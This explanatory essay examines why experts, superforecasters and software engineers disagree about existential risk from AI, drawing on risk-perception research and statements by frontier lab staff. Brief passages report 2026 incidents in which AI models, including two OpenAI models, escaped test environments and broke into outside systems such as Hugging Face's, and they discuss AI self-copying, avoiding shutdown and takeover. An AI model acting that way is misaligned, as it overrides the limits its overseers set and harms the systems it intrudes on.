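Doubters might change their minds if they studied the arguments more thoroughly than a short talk or text allows. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to test this. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people sceptical about existential risk from AI and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The concerned participants were experts recommended by the wider effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

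For eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and questioned one another on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. They then estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

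Each group's median moved by a fifth, and the concerned group's final median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Not all of this small change was due to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments were responding to AI better than they had expected.

The sceptics knew the arguments. In a survey at the end, each side summarised the other's case much as that side did itself. The sceptics also gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, while the concerned group gave 88%. They put the chance of some severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, not far below the concerned group's 40%. But they expected change to take longer. The median concerned participant thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045,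 and the median sceptic in 2450.

The project shows that informed doubt exists, but not how common it is. The institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already kept their low estimates through an earlier forecasting tournament. People also rarely give up their positions in projects like this, whatever the subject. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* studied scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents, and only about 34% clearly reported that anyone's beliefs had changed.

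### Different standards of evidence

The debates suggest a rival explanation, that both sides know the arguments but disagree about how much an argument can prove. The Forecasting Research Institute found that concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for predicting the future, and wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated.

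Some of Field's respondents had the same reaction to their reading. One complained that the text offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected that its author "extrapolate[s] naively from a graph". These experts had just read a version of the argument, and reading it again wouldn't have answered their objections.

The institute also looked for events that would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR, or a similar organisation, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. If that happened by 2030, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold increase, compared with a rise of a fifth after eight weeks of debate. But the sceptics thought such a finding was very unlikely, and 1% would still be far below the concerned group's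 estimate. The incidents in 2026 in which AI models broke into outside systems during tests are related evidence, but they didn't demonstrate all three abilities.

Superforecasters don't seem reluctant to predict harm in general. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, they gave a 70% chance, compared with the experts' 62%, that AI will cause a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Disasters of that size, unlike human extinction, have many precedents.

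Part of the disagreement is about which outcome needs explaining. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group argued that many things would have to go right for it to survive. If five independent conditions each have a 50% chance, all five will occur about 3% of the time. The probability of extinction is then about 3% if extinction requires all five, but about 97% if survival does. The two groups can reach these different answers without misunderstanding each other.

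A reader who commented on the institute's results thought the concerned group might have to use long arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason for making them. He or she thought it a bad sign that the case had failed to persuade people chosen for their good predictions.

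Track records don't yet show whose standard works better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts that superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025. More questions will have answers in 2030, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* proposes using them to check whether people who predict well five to eight years ahead hold different views on existential risk, though this would still be indirect evidence about 2100.

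*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, shows how two people can give different estimates of AI risk without disagreeing about the facts. Suppose a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6, because one side has a star, and at most 4 in 6, because the three unseen sides might have stars too. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI is mostly like uncertainty about the unseen sides, which comes from ignorance rather than chance. Someone who counts only what the evidence has established will therefore give a lower number for AI risk than someone who counts everything it hasn't ruled out.

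### Engineers and the burden of proof

No survey appears to have tested what ordinary software engineers know about these arguments. Most of the AI experts Field surveyed were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, so most web developers probably couldn't explain it. Unfamiliarity therefore probably helps explain why many engineers have no firm view, and perhaps why some reject a version of the arguments that no specialist defends. It can't explain the doubt of someone like Sean Goedecke, a software blogger who read a million words of Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing and still found extinction too silly to believe.

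Some engineers who doubt the risk may be applying the standard they use at work, where a failed test counts for more than an elegant argument that a program is correct. If so, better explanations of the risk will persuade few of them, though many might change their minds after a demonstration they could reproduce.

Engineering has more than one standard of proof. A programmer who receives a bug report usually asks for steps to reproduce the fault, and may close the report if nobody can supply them. A company that makes pacemakers has to show that new software is safe before releasing it, even if nobody has seen it fail. Many doubters expect evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, as they would for a bug, while many worried researchers expect evidence that advanced AI is safe, as they would for a pacemaker. An engineer who accepts both standards has to decide which one applies to AI, and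 that depends on whether people could recover from the first serious failure.

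## How experts and the public judged the risks of earlier technologies

Like AI, some earlier technologies frightened outsiders more than they did many technical people. In the 1970s the nuclear industry was confident that its safety systems would contain almost any accident, and many experts attributed public opposition to emotion. Psychologists began to study the disagreement, and their findings support a much narrower claim than the common summary that experts worry less because they know more. If that summary were right, software engineers' doubt about an AI catastrophe would largely reflect their knowledge.

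### Thirty hazards and fifteen experts

*Rating the Risks* (1979), by the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, describes a study in which people compared the risks of 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. Each person ranked the items by risk, gave the least risky one a score of 10, and scored the others against it, so a score of 200 meant 20 times as risky. Tasks like this are the basis of *psychometric studies of risk*, in which people rate many hazards on numerical scales.

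The public was represented by 40 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, 30 students, and 25 members of a business and professional club called the Active Club. The experts were 15 people from around the United States whose work involved assessing risks. Slovic printed the rankings in *Perception of risk* (1987), where 1 is the most risky. Some of them were:

| Hazard | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts |
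|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Pesticides | 9 | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The experts were famously less worried about nuclear power than the lay groups were, but they ranked X-rays as far riskier than any lay group did, so they can't have thought radiation was harmless. The lay groups also disagreed with one another. For example, the Active Club ranked pesticides as much less risky than the students did.

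The experts' risk scores followed each hazard's annual deaths so closely that the psychologists thought experts treated the two as the same thing. Lay scores followed annual deaths only loosely. The League members and students estimated that nuclear power killed fewer people in a normal year than any other item, but they were afraid of a disastrous year. For such a year, almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people, and over 25% expected at least 100,000 deaths. The US government's Reactor Safety Study had calculated that the worst credible accident would kill 3,300 people promptly, and that the odds against one of that size in the next year were about two million to one.

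Respondents also rated the hazards on nine qualities, such as whether people faced the risk voluntarily and whether scientists understood it. The ratings were correlated, and the psychologists reduced them to two dimensions. *Dread* covers risks that seem catastrophic, deadly and uncontrollable, while *unfamiliarity* covers risks that seem new, poorly understood and slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of every scale. League members' and students' risk scores could be predicted almost perfectly from dread, deadliness and their estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. The experts' scores were unrelated to any of the nine qualities.

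An AI catastrophe would presumably also score near the worst end of most of these scales. That could lead the public to overrate the risk, or it could mean that people are answering a different question. Someone who counts expected deaths in a typical year and someone who asks how bad things could get may agree on every fact and still rank AI differently. A developer who ranks job loss above extinction may be thinking about a typical year rather than the worst case.

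### How thin the evidence was

Fifteen people is a very small sample for generalizing about experts. The group included a geographer, a lawyer and an economist, and none of them could have been an expert on all 30 hazards.

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed this study and eight others that compared experts with the public. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and in the later ones the experts differed from the public in ways besides expertise that are known to affect people's views of risk.

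*The role of expertise in risk communication* (Gutteling and Kuttschreuter, 2002) compared the views of Dutch computer experts and 253 members of the public on the millennium bug, the danger that older programs would fail in 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Of the experts, 93% were men, compared with 63% of the public, and 88% were highly educated, compared with 41%. The experts were also ten years younger on average. A difference of opinion between the groups might therefore have come from sex, age or schooling as well as from knowledge of computers. The same problem would affect any survey that compared the views on AI of software engineers, who are mostly men, with those of the general public.

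According to Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, only one earlier study had checked whether experts judged risks correctly, and it used a mixed group of 15 experts. They tested insurance underwriters and university students, asking them to estimate how often various events kill people. The underwriters did only modestly better, and both groups made similar overestimates. Wright and colleagues say both groups were quite good at ranking the events.

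Thomson, Önkal and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Aviation Risk Perception* (2004) and found clearer evidence that experts judge risks better. They asked 36 experienced pilots and 28 trainees to rate the risk of 13 kinds of helicopter incident. All were Turkish men who had attended the same military schools, but the pilots averaged 2,412 hours of flying and the trainees 55. The pilots' ratings matched the incidents' true frequencies more closely. The pilots also rated five of the incidents as significantly less risky than the trainees did, and none as significantly more risky. Their average rating for an electrical failure was 29.6 out of 100, compared with 49.8 for the trainees.

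Experience can make people both calmer and more accurate. But these pilots also tended to make riskier choices in hypothetical emergencies if they had more flying hours, which the researchers thought might be a sign of overconfidence.

After every accident, a committee investigated the causes and sent a report to all units, and the pilots discussed it. Many experts lack this kind of feedback. Thomson and colleagues use a framework by Fergus Bolger and George Wright to explain why it matters. Experts should judge well if the question resembles their daily work and they get good data and feedback on their earlier judgments. If both conditions fail, there is no reason to expect professionals to do better than people with no experience.

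### Experts on the hazards they manage

Slovic (2012) writes in *The perception gap* that most radiation specialists rate nuclear power and nuclear waste as less risky than the public does, but rate medical X-rays and radon, a natural gas that can collect in houses, as more risky.

In 1994, the Swedish psychologists Lennart Sjöberg and Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg found a similar pattern among experts on nuclear waste and radiation. *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018), from CARISMAND, a European project on disasters, summarises their study. The experts rated every hazard of nuclear technology as low, but rated the risk from radon as high as the public did. Their knowledge of radiation alone therefore doesn't explain the low nuclear ratings, because it should have made them less worried about radon too.

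One difference between the hazards is that people in the experts' profession run reactors and waste stores, whereas radon occurs naturally. People who manage a hazard know its safeguards, which is a good reason to be calm. They may also overestimate their control over it, or have chosen the job because the danger never bothered them. Or the experts may have been right about both hazards, since radon does cause many lung cancers. The ratings alone are not enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

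CARISMAND also reports that experts' risk judgments have the same structure as the public's. This contradicts the finding that dread and the other qualities were unrelated to the judgments of the 15 American experts. It seems more plausible that the sample was too small to detect a relationship.

### Nuclear waste and the scientist's field

In 1990 researchers at the University of New Mexico carried out a much larger survey in two states with a lot of nuclear industry, Colorado and New Mexico. Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, compared scientists with the public and with three other groups. The scientists were members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), drawn from its sections for engineering, medicine and four natural sciences, so most weren't specialists in nuclear waste. The table gives the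 share of each group who saw "extreme" or "a lot of" risk:

| Group | People | Producing nuclear energy | Transporting waste | Storing waste permanently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental group members | 947 | 69% | 71% | 69% |
| General public | 1,098 | 52% | 65% | 56% |
| Business association members | 821 | 29% | 37% | 35% |
| State legislators | 98 | 28% | 27% | 27% |
| Scientists | 1,011 | 26% | 28% | 25% |

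The scientists were less than half as likely as the public to see a lot of risk in transporting or permanently storing radioactive waste. Scientific knowledge may not explain this difference, because state legislators gave almost the same answers as the scientists, and business people were much closer to the scientists than to the public. Few people in either group can have known much about radiation. Perhaps established professionals tend to trust the institutions that manage such hazards, whatever they studied. The survey method could also explain some of the gap, because the public answered by telephone and everyone else by post.

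The scientists were concerned about radioactive waste too, rating how critical it was for government to reduce the risk at an average of 7.7 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for the public. Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US Department of Energy, funded the survey, though the published results don't obviously favor the lab.

Scientists also disagreed among themselves. *Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) compared 1,011 scientists and engineers, apparently the same people, by field and employer. Life scientists saw more danger in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, people who worked for universities or for state and local government saw more danger than business consultants and people who worked for federal organisations or private research laboratories.

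Barke and Jenkins-Smith report that these differences were statistically significant, but with a sample that size, even a gap of little more than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale can be significant.

Both kinds of scientist had relevant knowledge, since physicists know more about how a container holds radioactive material and biologists know more about how a leak would affect living things. But the life scientists were also more strongly opposed to imposing risks on people who hadn't agreed to them, so a physicist and a biologist who accepted the same estimate of the risk of a leak could still disagree about whether to build the storage site.

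### Toxicologists and their employers

Chemicals are the clearest case of knowledge making experts calmer. In the late 1980s Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Slovic began surveying 170 American toxicologists and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon, and published the results in 1992. *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shorter version of the paper by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, explains that members of the public tended to see a chemical as either safe or dangerous, and to assume that even a small exposure would almost certainly cause harm. Toxicologists know that the dose decides whether a substance is poisonous. In a nationwide sample of the public, fewer than 25% recognised that exposure to a cancer-causing chemical doesn't make a person likely to get cancer.

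The effect of dose is a specific fact, well supported by experiments, that the experts knew and most of the public didn't. For engineers' doubt about AI to be as well founded, they would need to know a comparable fact about whether people can keep control of advanced AI. Engineers do know relevant things, such as how often a demonstration fails to become a product, but nothing as decisive as the effect of dose.

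The toxicologists agreed much less about their own methods. They tested chemicals mainly on animals, and many doubted that the results applied to people. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, in *Intuitive Toxicology II*, repeated the survey in Canada in 1993, and Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996), in *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, repeated it in Britain. One statement in all three surveys was that if a study shows a chemical causes cancer in animals, "we can be reasonably sure" that it will cause cancer in humans. The share who agreed depended on where they worked:

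| Country | Toxicologists surveyed | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 170 | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada | 150 | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain | 312 | 30% | 39% | 35% |

The gap between industry and universities was 27 points in the United States, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. Each Canadian group had between 37 and 60 people, so the Canadian gap alone could be due to chance, but the difference was in the same direction in all three countries.

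In Britain, 52% of industry toxicologists agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, compared with 37% of academics. The industry figure fell to 30% when the test had found cancer, while the academic figure hardly changed. The industry toxicologists' doubts look like bias in favour of their employers, because they arose only when the result was unwelcome.

There is a respectable technical reason to doubt animal studies, though. Laboratories give animals very high doses, which can cause cancers that ordinary exposure wouldn't, and 86% of all the British toxicologists surveyed thought this made the studies overestimate the risk to people. Toxicologists in industry had more experience of testing and may have known the problem best. They were also less likely to be women (23%, compared with 38% of the academics), and women rated 27 of the survey's 29 hazards as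 riskier than men did. Slovic and colleagues thought that toxicologists' employers did affect their views, but warned that they couldn't separate this effect from these other differences.

In both repeat surveys, the toxicologists also read a table of results from four experiments on rats and mice and judged how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. Only eight Canadians and eight Britons agreed with an official American panel on all four. These specialists all had the same laboratory data and were answering a question from their own field. Researchers have no such data on AI, so there is little reason to expect them to agree about it.

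### Gene technology and nanotechnology

The popular rule that experts worry less than the public about a technology holds better for genetically modified food than for most technologies. Pew Research Center reported in 2015 that 88% of 3,748 AAAS members thought it generally safe to eat, compared with 37% of 2,002 American adults. This was the widest gap among the 13 issues Pew compared. Most of these scientists didn't work on crops, but people had been eating modified food for about 20 years and the scientists could rely on a large body of safety research.

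In the 1970s, the scientists who first combined DNA from different organisms warned that they might accidentally create something dangerous. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, recount that leaders in the field soon regretted mentioning it, because newspapers and politicians turned remote possibilities into frightening stories. Experiments went on without producing the feared organisms, and the US government relaxed its rules. The episode shows that a sincere warning from a technology's makers can turn out to be exaggerated. But unlike those scientists, who became less worried as evidence came in, some of the people building AI have grown more worried as their systems have improved.

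Scientists again worried more than the public about some dangers of nanotechnology, which uses particles and structures far too small to see. Dietram Scheufele and colleagues (2007) surveyed 363 leading American nanotechnology researchers and 1,015 adults. More than 30% of the researchers were concerned about new health problems, compared with 20% of the public, and 20% of the researchers were concerned about new kinds of pollution, compared with 15% of the public. Even so, the researchers were more optimistic than the public about the benefits. Scheufele explained that they were concerned more because nobody had done the research than because they knew of problems.

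In the same year, however, Michael Siegrist and colleagues reported that 375 Swiss laypeople saw more risk in nanotechnology applications than 46 experts did. Shirley Ho, Scheufele and Elizabeth Corley found in 2011 that the American public also judged nanotechnology, on the whole, riskier and less beneficial than experts did. Scientists therefore seem to have worried more than the public only about particular dangers that they knew nobody had studied properly.

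That is a plausible reason for technical people to worry more than outsiders, and it applies to AI because researchers know how little anyone understands about controlling systems more capable than people. AI experts have given higher odds than the public has of a large accident by 2050. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because most people in 2007 had barely heard of nanotechnology, while AI is in the news every day.

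### Judging a catastrophe with no record

Car experts could count crashes, and toxicologists could at least test chemicals on rats, but there are no AI catastrophes to count. Nuclear power, the hazard that made this research famous, was closer to AI in this respect, because experts in the 1970s had no record of major reactor disasters. They instead estimated the risk with *fault trees*, diagrams that list the ways a system could fail and combine the probability of each step.

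A fault tree leaves out whatever its author didn't think of. Slovic and colleagues tested how well people allow for this by showing them a tree of reasons a car might not start. People who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw the tree without its branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. They should have put 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put only about twice as much there as the first group. Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience did almost as badly.

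An engineer who lists the ways an AI system could escape control and finds a safeguard against each may be making the same mistake. Slovic and colleagues also describe the opposite mistake. People judge an event more likely when they can easily picture it, so a researcher who has spent years imagining takeovers may overestimate how likely they are.

The physicist John Holdren raised a further problem for very low estimates of the risk from reactors. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a meltdown at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the true figure is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about 11 in a million, and most of it comes from the possible mistake. A later official review of the Reactor Safety Study accepted part of this criticism, concluding about the study's margins of error, "we are certain that the error bands are understated".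 The same reasoning applies to an engineer who is almost sure that AI can't cause a catastrophe. The argument doesn't show that the danger is large, because the result depends on how wrong the analysis might be, and I have assumed that number in this example.

Reactor analysts knew how often pumps and valves failed, but nobody has comparable figures for the steps in an AI takeover. Accidents also provided a partial check on the nuclear estimates, whereas nobody would be left to check an estimate of the risk of human extinction after it happened. The Chernobyl explosion of 1986 killed about 30 people within months, and a forum led by the United Nations later projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed, far fewer than many of the lay respondents had imagined.

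By Bolger and Wright's standard, neither software engineers nor safety researchers have earned much trust as judges of the overall probability of an AI catastrophe. The question is unlike most engineers' daily work, and nobody gets feedback on their estimates. Both groups deserve more trust on narrower questions whose answers soon become known, such as how quickly AI models will improve or whether a particular safeguard works.

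Smaller incidents may not bring the two sides together. Some people thought the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor proved that a catastrophic meltdown was possible, while others gained confidence because the safety systems had contained the damage. People can draw the same two conclusions from the 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems.

Software engineers have little in common with Slovic's 15 experts, who assessed risks for a living. They are more like a chemist asked about nuclear waste or a physicist asked about genetically modified food, with technical training in a neighbouring field. Scientists who dismissed the alarm over modified food could be siding with the specialists, but many AI specialists are raising the alarm themselves, so an engineer who deferred to them would become more worried. The earlier studies therefore don't predict that engineers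 will doubt the warnings. They also measured how dangerous people thought a hazard was, not how sure they were, and the two may vary differently with people's distance from a technology.

The effect of employer is harder to apply to AI. If the pattern among toxicologists held, people who work for AI companies would see the least danger. Field's industry respondents were far less worried than the safety researchers, but many of the loudest warnings in 2026 came from staff at frontier labs. Most software engineers work for neither an AI company nor a university, and the older surveys had no group quite like them.

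People's judgments about AI risk may partly reflect their general attitudes toward risk. Slovic argues in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that values and ideology influence scientists as well as the public, particularly when scientists work at the limits of their expertise. Among the Canadian toxicologists, those who saw more danger in nuclear power also tended to see more in chemical pollution (a correlation of 0.50) and even in street drugs (0.32). An engineer who is relaxed about AI may likewise be relaxed about pesticides and nuclear waste, and may have been so before learning to program.

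## How distance from a technology affects certainty about it

People who build a technology are sometimes less sure of it than people who use it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie noticed this in the history of nuclear missiles and called it the *certainty trough*. It seems to explain why staff at frontier labs sound more alarmed about AI than many of the software engineers who use their models, but its prediction depends on what the engineers are sure of, which hardly anyone has measured.

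### The missile engineers

*Inventing Accuracy* (MacKenzie, 1990) traces how engineers learned to make missiles land close to targets thousands of kilometres away. Military planners relied on the accuracy figures, but nobody could fully check them. The United States tested its land-based missiles by firing them from California into the Pacific, whereas in a war they would have flown over the Arctic, through a slightly different gravitational field. Engineers therefore had to infer how accurate the missiles would be on the wartime route.

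The guidance engineers knew the assumptions behind the figures and had reservations about them. People who were committed to the missile programme but hadn't produced the figures tended to accept them as facts. The strongest doubts came from outsiders, including supporters of rival weapons. Senator Barry Goldwater, who favoured crewed bombers, said publicly in 1964 that the missiles were not dependable.

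MacKenzie drew this as a curve, with distance from the makers on the horizontal axis and uncertainty on the vertical axis. Uncertainty is fairly high among the makers, lowest among committed users and highest among opponents. The dip is called the "certainty trough", although the people in it are the most certain.

The curve is based on interviews and historical documents and has no numbers on it. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) also cites research on other subjects and argues that confidence doesn't simply rise with closeness to a technology, but he presents the curve as schematic. It describes a pattern that sometimes occurs and doesn't predict the size of the difference in confidence between makers and users.

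Users of a technology may not hear about its makers' doubts. *Wrong, but Useful*, a 2013 study of people who model infectious diseases, quotes a modeller who thought it "very dangerous to say you don't believe this model" to a policymaker. Another feared that officials would ignore important advice if modellers were too open about its uncertainty. Modellers who act on these fears express fewer doubts than they have, which leaves users more certain of the results than the modellers are.

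### Climate modellers and their critics

MacKenzie's curve is based on the assumption that makers are the best judges of their own work. Myanna Lahsen challenged this in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), after observing and interviewing climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they dealt with. The modellers built general circulation models, programs that simulate the climate to project how greenhouse gases will change it. Lahsen found that the modellers were sometimes less able than users to see their models' shortcomings.

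Some of these users were meteorologists who wanted to check the models at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. They complained that the modellers had a "fortress mentality" and ignored outside ideas. *Truth Machines* (2006), a post on Climate Audit, a blog critical of mainstream climate research, quotes this passage from Lahsen's article and her account of modellers joking about a "dream button" that would blow up a satellite whose data contradicted their model. The joke is weak evidence of overconfidence because, as one commenter pointed out, people who make such jokes may be well aware of the problem.

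The climate modeller Isaac Held replied under the post that most modellers spend the bulk of their time comparing their models with observations. He also gave a reason to take the models seriously in a dispute about how warming varies with height in the tropics. Models, simple theory and measurements agreed on the pattern during El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, so it was surprising that long-term measurements showed a different one. So makers who resist a criticism may have good reasons, and an observer can't tell from their confidence alone whether they do.

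Lahsen also found it hard to separate makers from users, partly because several groups contribute to a climate model. The distinction is at least as hard to draw with AI. A developer who builds a customer service agent on a purchased model is both a user of the model and the maker of the agent. Staff at Anthropic, where Claude writes over 90% of the code, use their own product more heavily than most customers do.

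Developers may resemble Lahsen's meteorologists in knowing of failures that a model's builders discount, because they try AI models on old code and odd requests that the labs never tested. This would support the view that engineers' doubt comes from knowledge, at least their doubt about what today's models can do.

### What developers would be surer of

Most software engineers use models that other people built, so the trough predicts that those committed to AI will be surer of it than its makers. That could mean at least three things:

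| Claim | What the trough predicts | Effect on worry about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools do their work correctly | Committed developers are surer of this than makers | Little, if the claim is only about today's tools |
| AI will soon become far more powerful | Committed developers are surer of this than makers | More worry |
| People can keep powerful AI under control | Committed developers are surer of this than makers | Less worry |

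Only the claim about control straightforwardly explains engineers' doubt. If developers were surer than the labs that AI will soon be immensely powerful, they should find the warnings easier to believe. An engineer who thinks AI is overhyped and will never be powerful enough to be dangerous doesn't fit the certainty trough's description of a committed user.

Many developers aren't committed users. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 22% had an unfavourable view of using AI tools at work. A developer whose manager insists on a coding assistant may use it every day and still belong with the opponents on MacKenzie's curve. The theory is therefore too easy to defend, because a supporter can call every confident developer "committed" and every doubtful one "alienated". It can be tested only if somebody measures commitment separately from certainty.

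A person's p(doom) also differs from their certainty, which is greater the closer the estimate is to 0% or 100%. If a lab researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 15%, a developer at 1% and a campaigner at 99%, the researcher is the least certain of the three, while the developer and the campaigner are equally certain of opposite outcomes. Axios notes that a 10% estimate inside a lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Lab staff who give such figures are therefore mostly expressing doubt that AI is safe, as the certainty trough predicts for people who build a technology, and few of them claim to know that it will kill everyone.

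### What frontier lab staff have said

No one has surveyed a representative sample of frontier lab staff about catastrophic risk. Evidence of their views comes mainly from open letters, interviews and individual statements, all from people who chose to speak.

In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 13 current and former employees, mostly of OpenAI, listed risks ranging from entrenched inequality to a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". They were hopeful that people could adequately reduce these risks. Thirteen signatures are very weak evidence of how common the concern was.

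A much larger letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026. Its signers warned of a real risk that AI development "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the letter followed an incident in which two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Willison later counted 1,324 signers.

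The number of signatories is impressive, but they are only a small part of the workforce. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a rough count from the first day, based on LinkedIn staff numbers. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The other employees may have disagreed, missed the letter or disliked signing things. Mowshowitz also thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people.

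Signing the letter was fairly safe, since Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. The list also includes a recruiter and an account executive, who work at a frontier lab but don't make models.

The wording let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger, which Mowshowitz considers a strength. Comments from 70 signers show some of the range of opinion. A model trainer at OpenAI felt "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. A technical employee at Anthropic didn't think the pace of development was dangerous yet, and a data scientist at Meta thought good outcomes most likely but the chance of catastrophe high enough to take seriously. A senior software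 engineer at Google wrote that AI has no off switch "you can just flip", while Grady Booch, also a software engineer, had given the opposite reassurance in 2016.

The statements that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September are more like the guidance engineers' reservations, because they identify specific weak points. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, as saying that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Evan Hubinger said that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

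Even so, people close to the technology don't seem to share a single opinion. Coxon, who had worked at both companies, thought that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but that OpenAI's had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". That is one person's impression, but the difference in signing rates between the companies is consistent with it.

### The makers' confidence in AI's power

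Lab researchers sound much surer that AI will become powerful than that people will control it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, including seven who worked at frontier labs, four who used to and nine academics. They discussed how AI systems that could do AI research might lead to an intelligence explosion that eventually needs no people.

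Most of the lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often saw major obstacles, such as AI's inability to come up with groundbreaking ideas. There were exceptions, including a professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

The makers were surer of the technology's future power than people further away, which is close to the reverse of the trough. But one lab researcher was less sure about what would follow. He or she thought a model that was very good at coding would be nearly good enough to do AI research, and compared what came next to an "event horizon" that nobody could see past. The same person can be confident that powerful AI will arrive and very unsure what will happen afterwards.

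The study is too small to settle the matter. The team invited 182 people and 25 took part, ten of whom came through personal recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from an AI safety training programme. Field and colleagues also used Claude, a model made by one of the labs, to categorise the interviewees' positions. The academics in the study weren't ordinary users, and there was no group of working software developers.

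### Who joins a frontier lab

Lab researchers may be confident about AI's power because of what they see at work. A former lab researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the labs remember the old arguments for why progress would stall, and that those arguments "just turned out to be false". But interviewees at the labs said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join the labs. If 10% of qualified researchers expected AI to automate research soon, and they were five times as likely as the others to join a lab, they would make up 36% of the lab's researchers before any of them had seen an unreleased model.

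Each workplace also reinforces the views people arrive with. A lab researcher described leaders who raise the subject themselves and encourage staff to think about it. A PhD student said that academics who discuss an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The academics' scepticism may therefore owe as much to their surroundings as the lab staff's belief does. More sceptical interviewees said that labs have a financial reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors.

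The effect of distance on worry is harder to predict. Labs attract people who take powerful AI seriously, and these people are more likely than others to have thought about its dangers. But the most frightened people may refuse to help build it, and some employees who become frightened leave, as Coxon did. Who joins and who leaves could therefore make lab staff as a group more or less worried than other researchers, regardless of what they learn at work.

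This weakens the comparison with missiles. The guidance engineers' doubts deserved attention because they came from working on the parts that might fail. A lab employee's warning deserves the same attention when it is based on something the employee saw, such as a safety method that works only partly, but less when it is based on a belief the employee held before applying for the job.

### Whether AI fits the curve

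The existing data can't show whether the trough holds for AI. Nobody has asked lab staff, developers and opponents the same question about control and how sure they are of their answers. Lab staff have voiced serious doubts about safety, which fits the trough, but the most outspoken may not be typical. The web developers in the 2025 Devographics survey were mostly neutral about existential risk, which doesn't seem to match the confidence expected of committed users.

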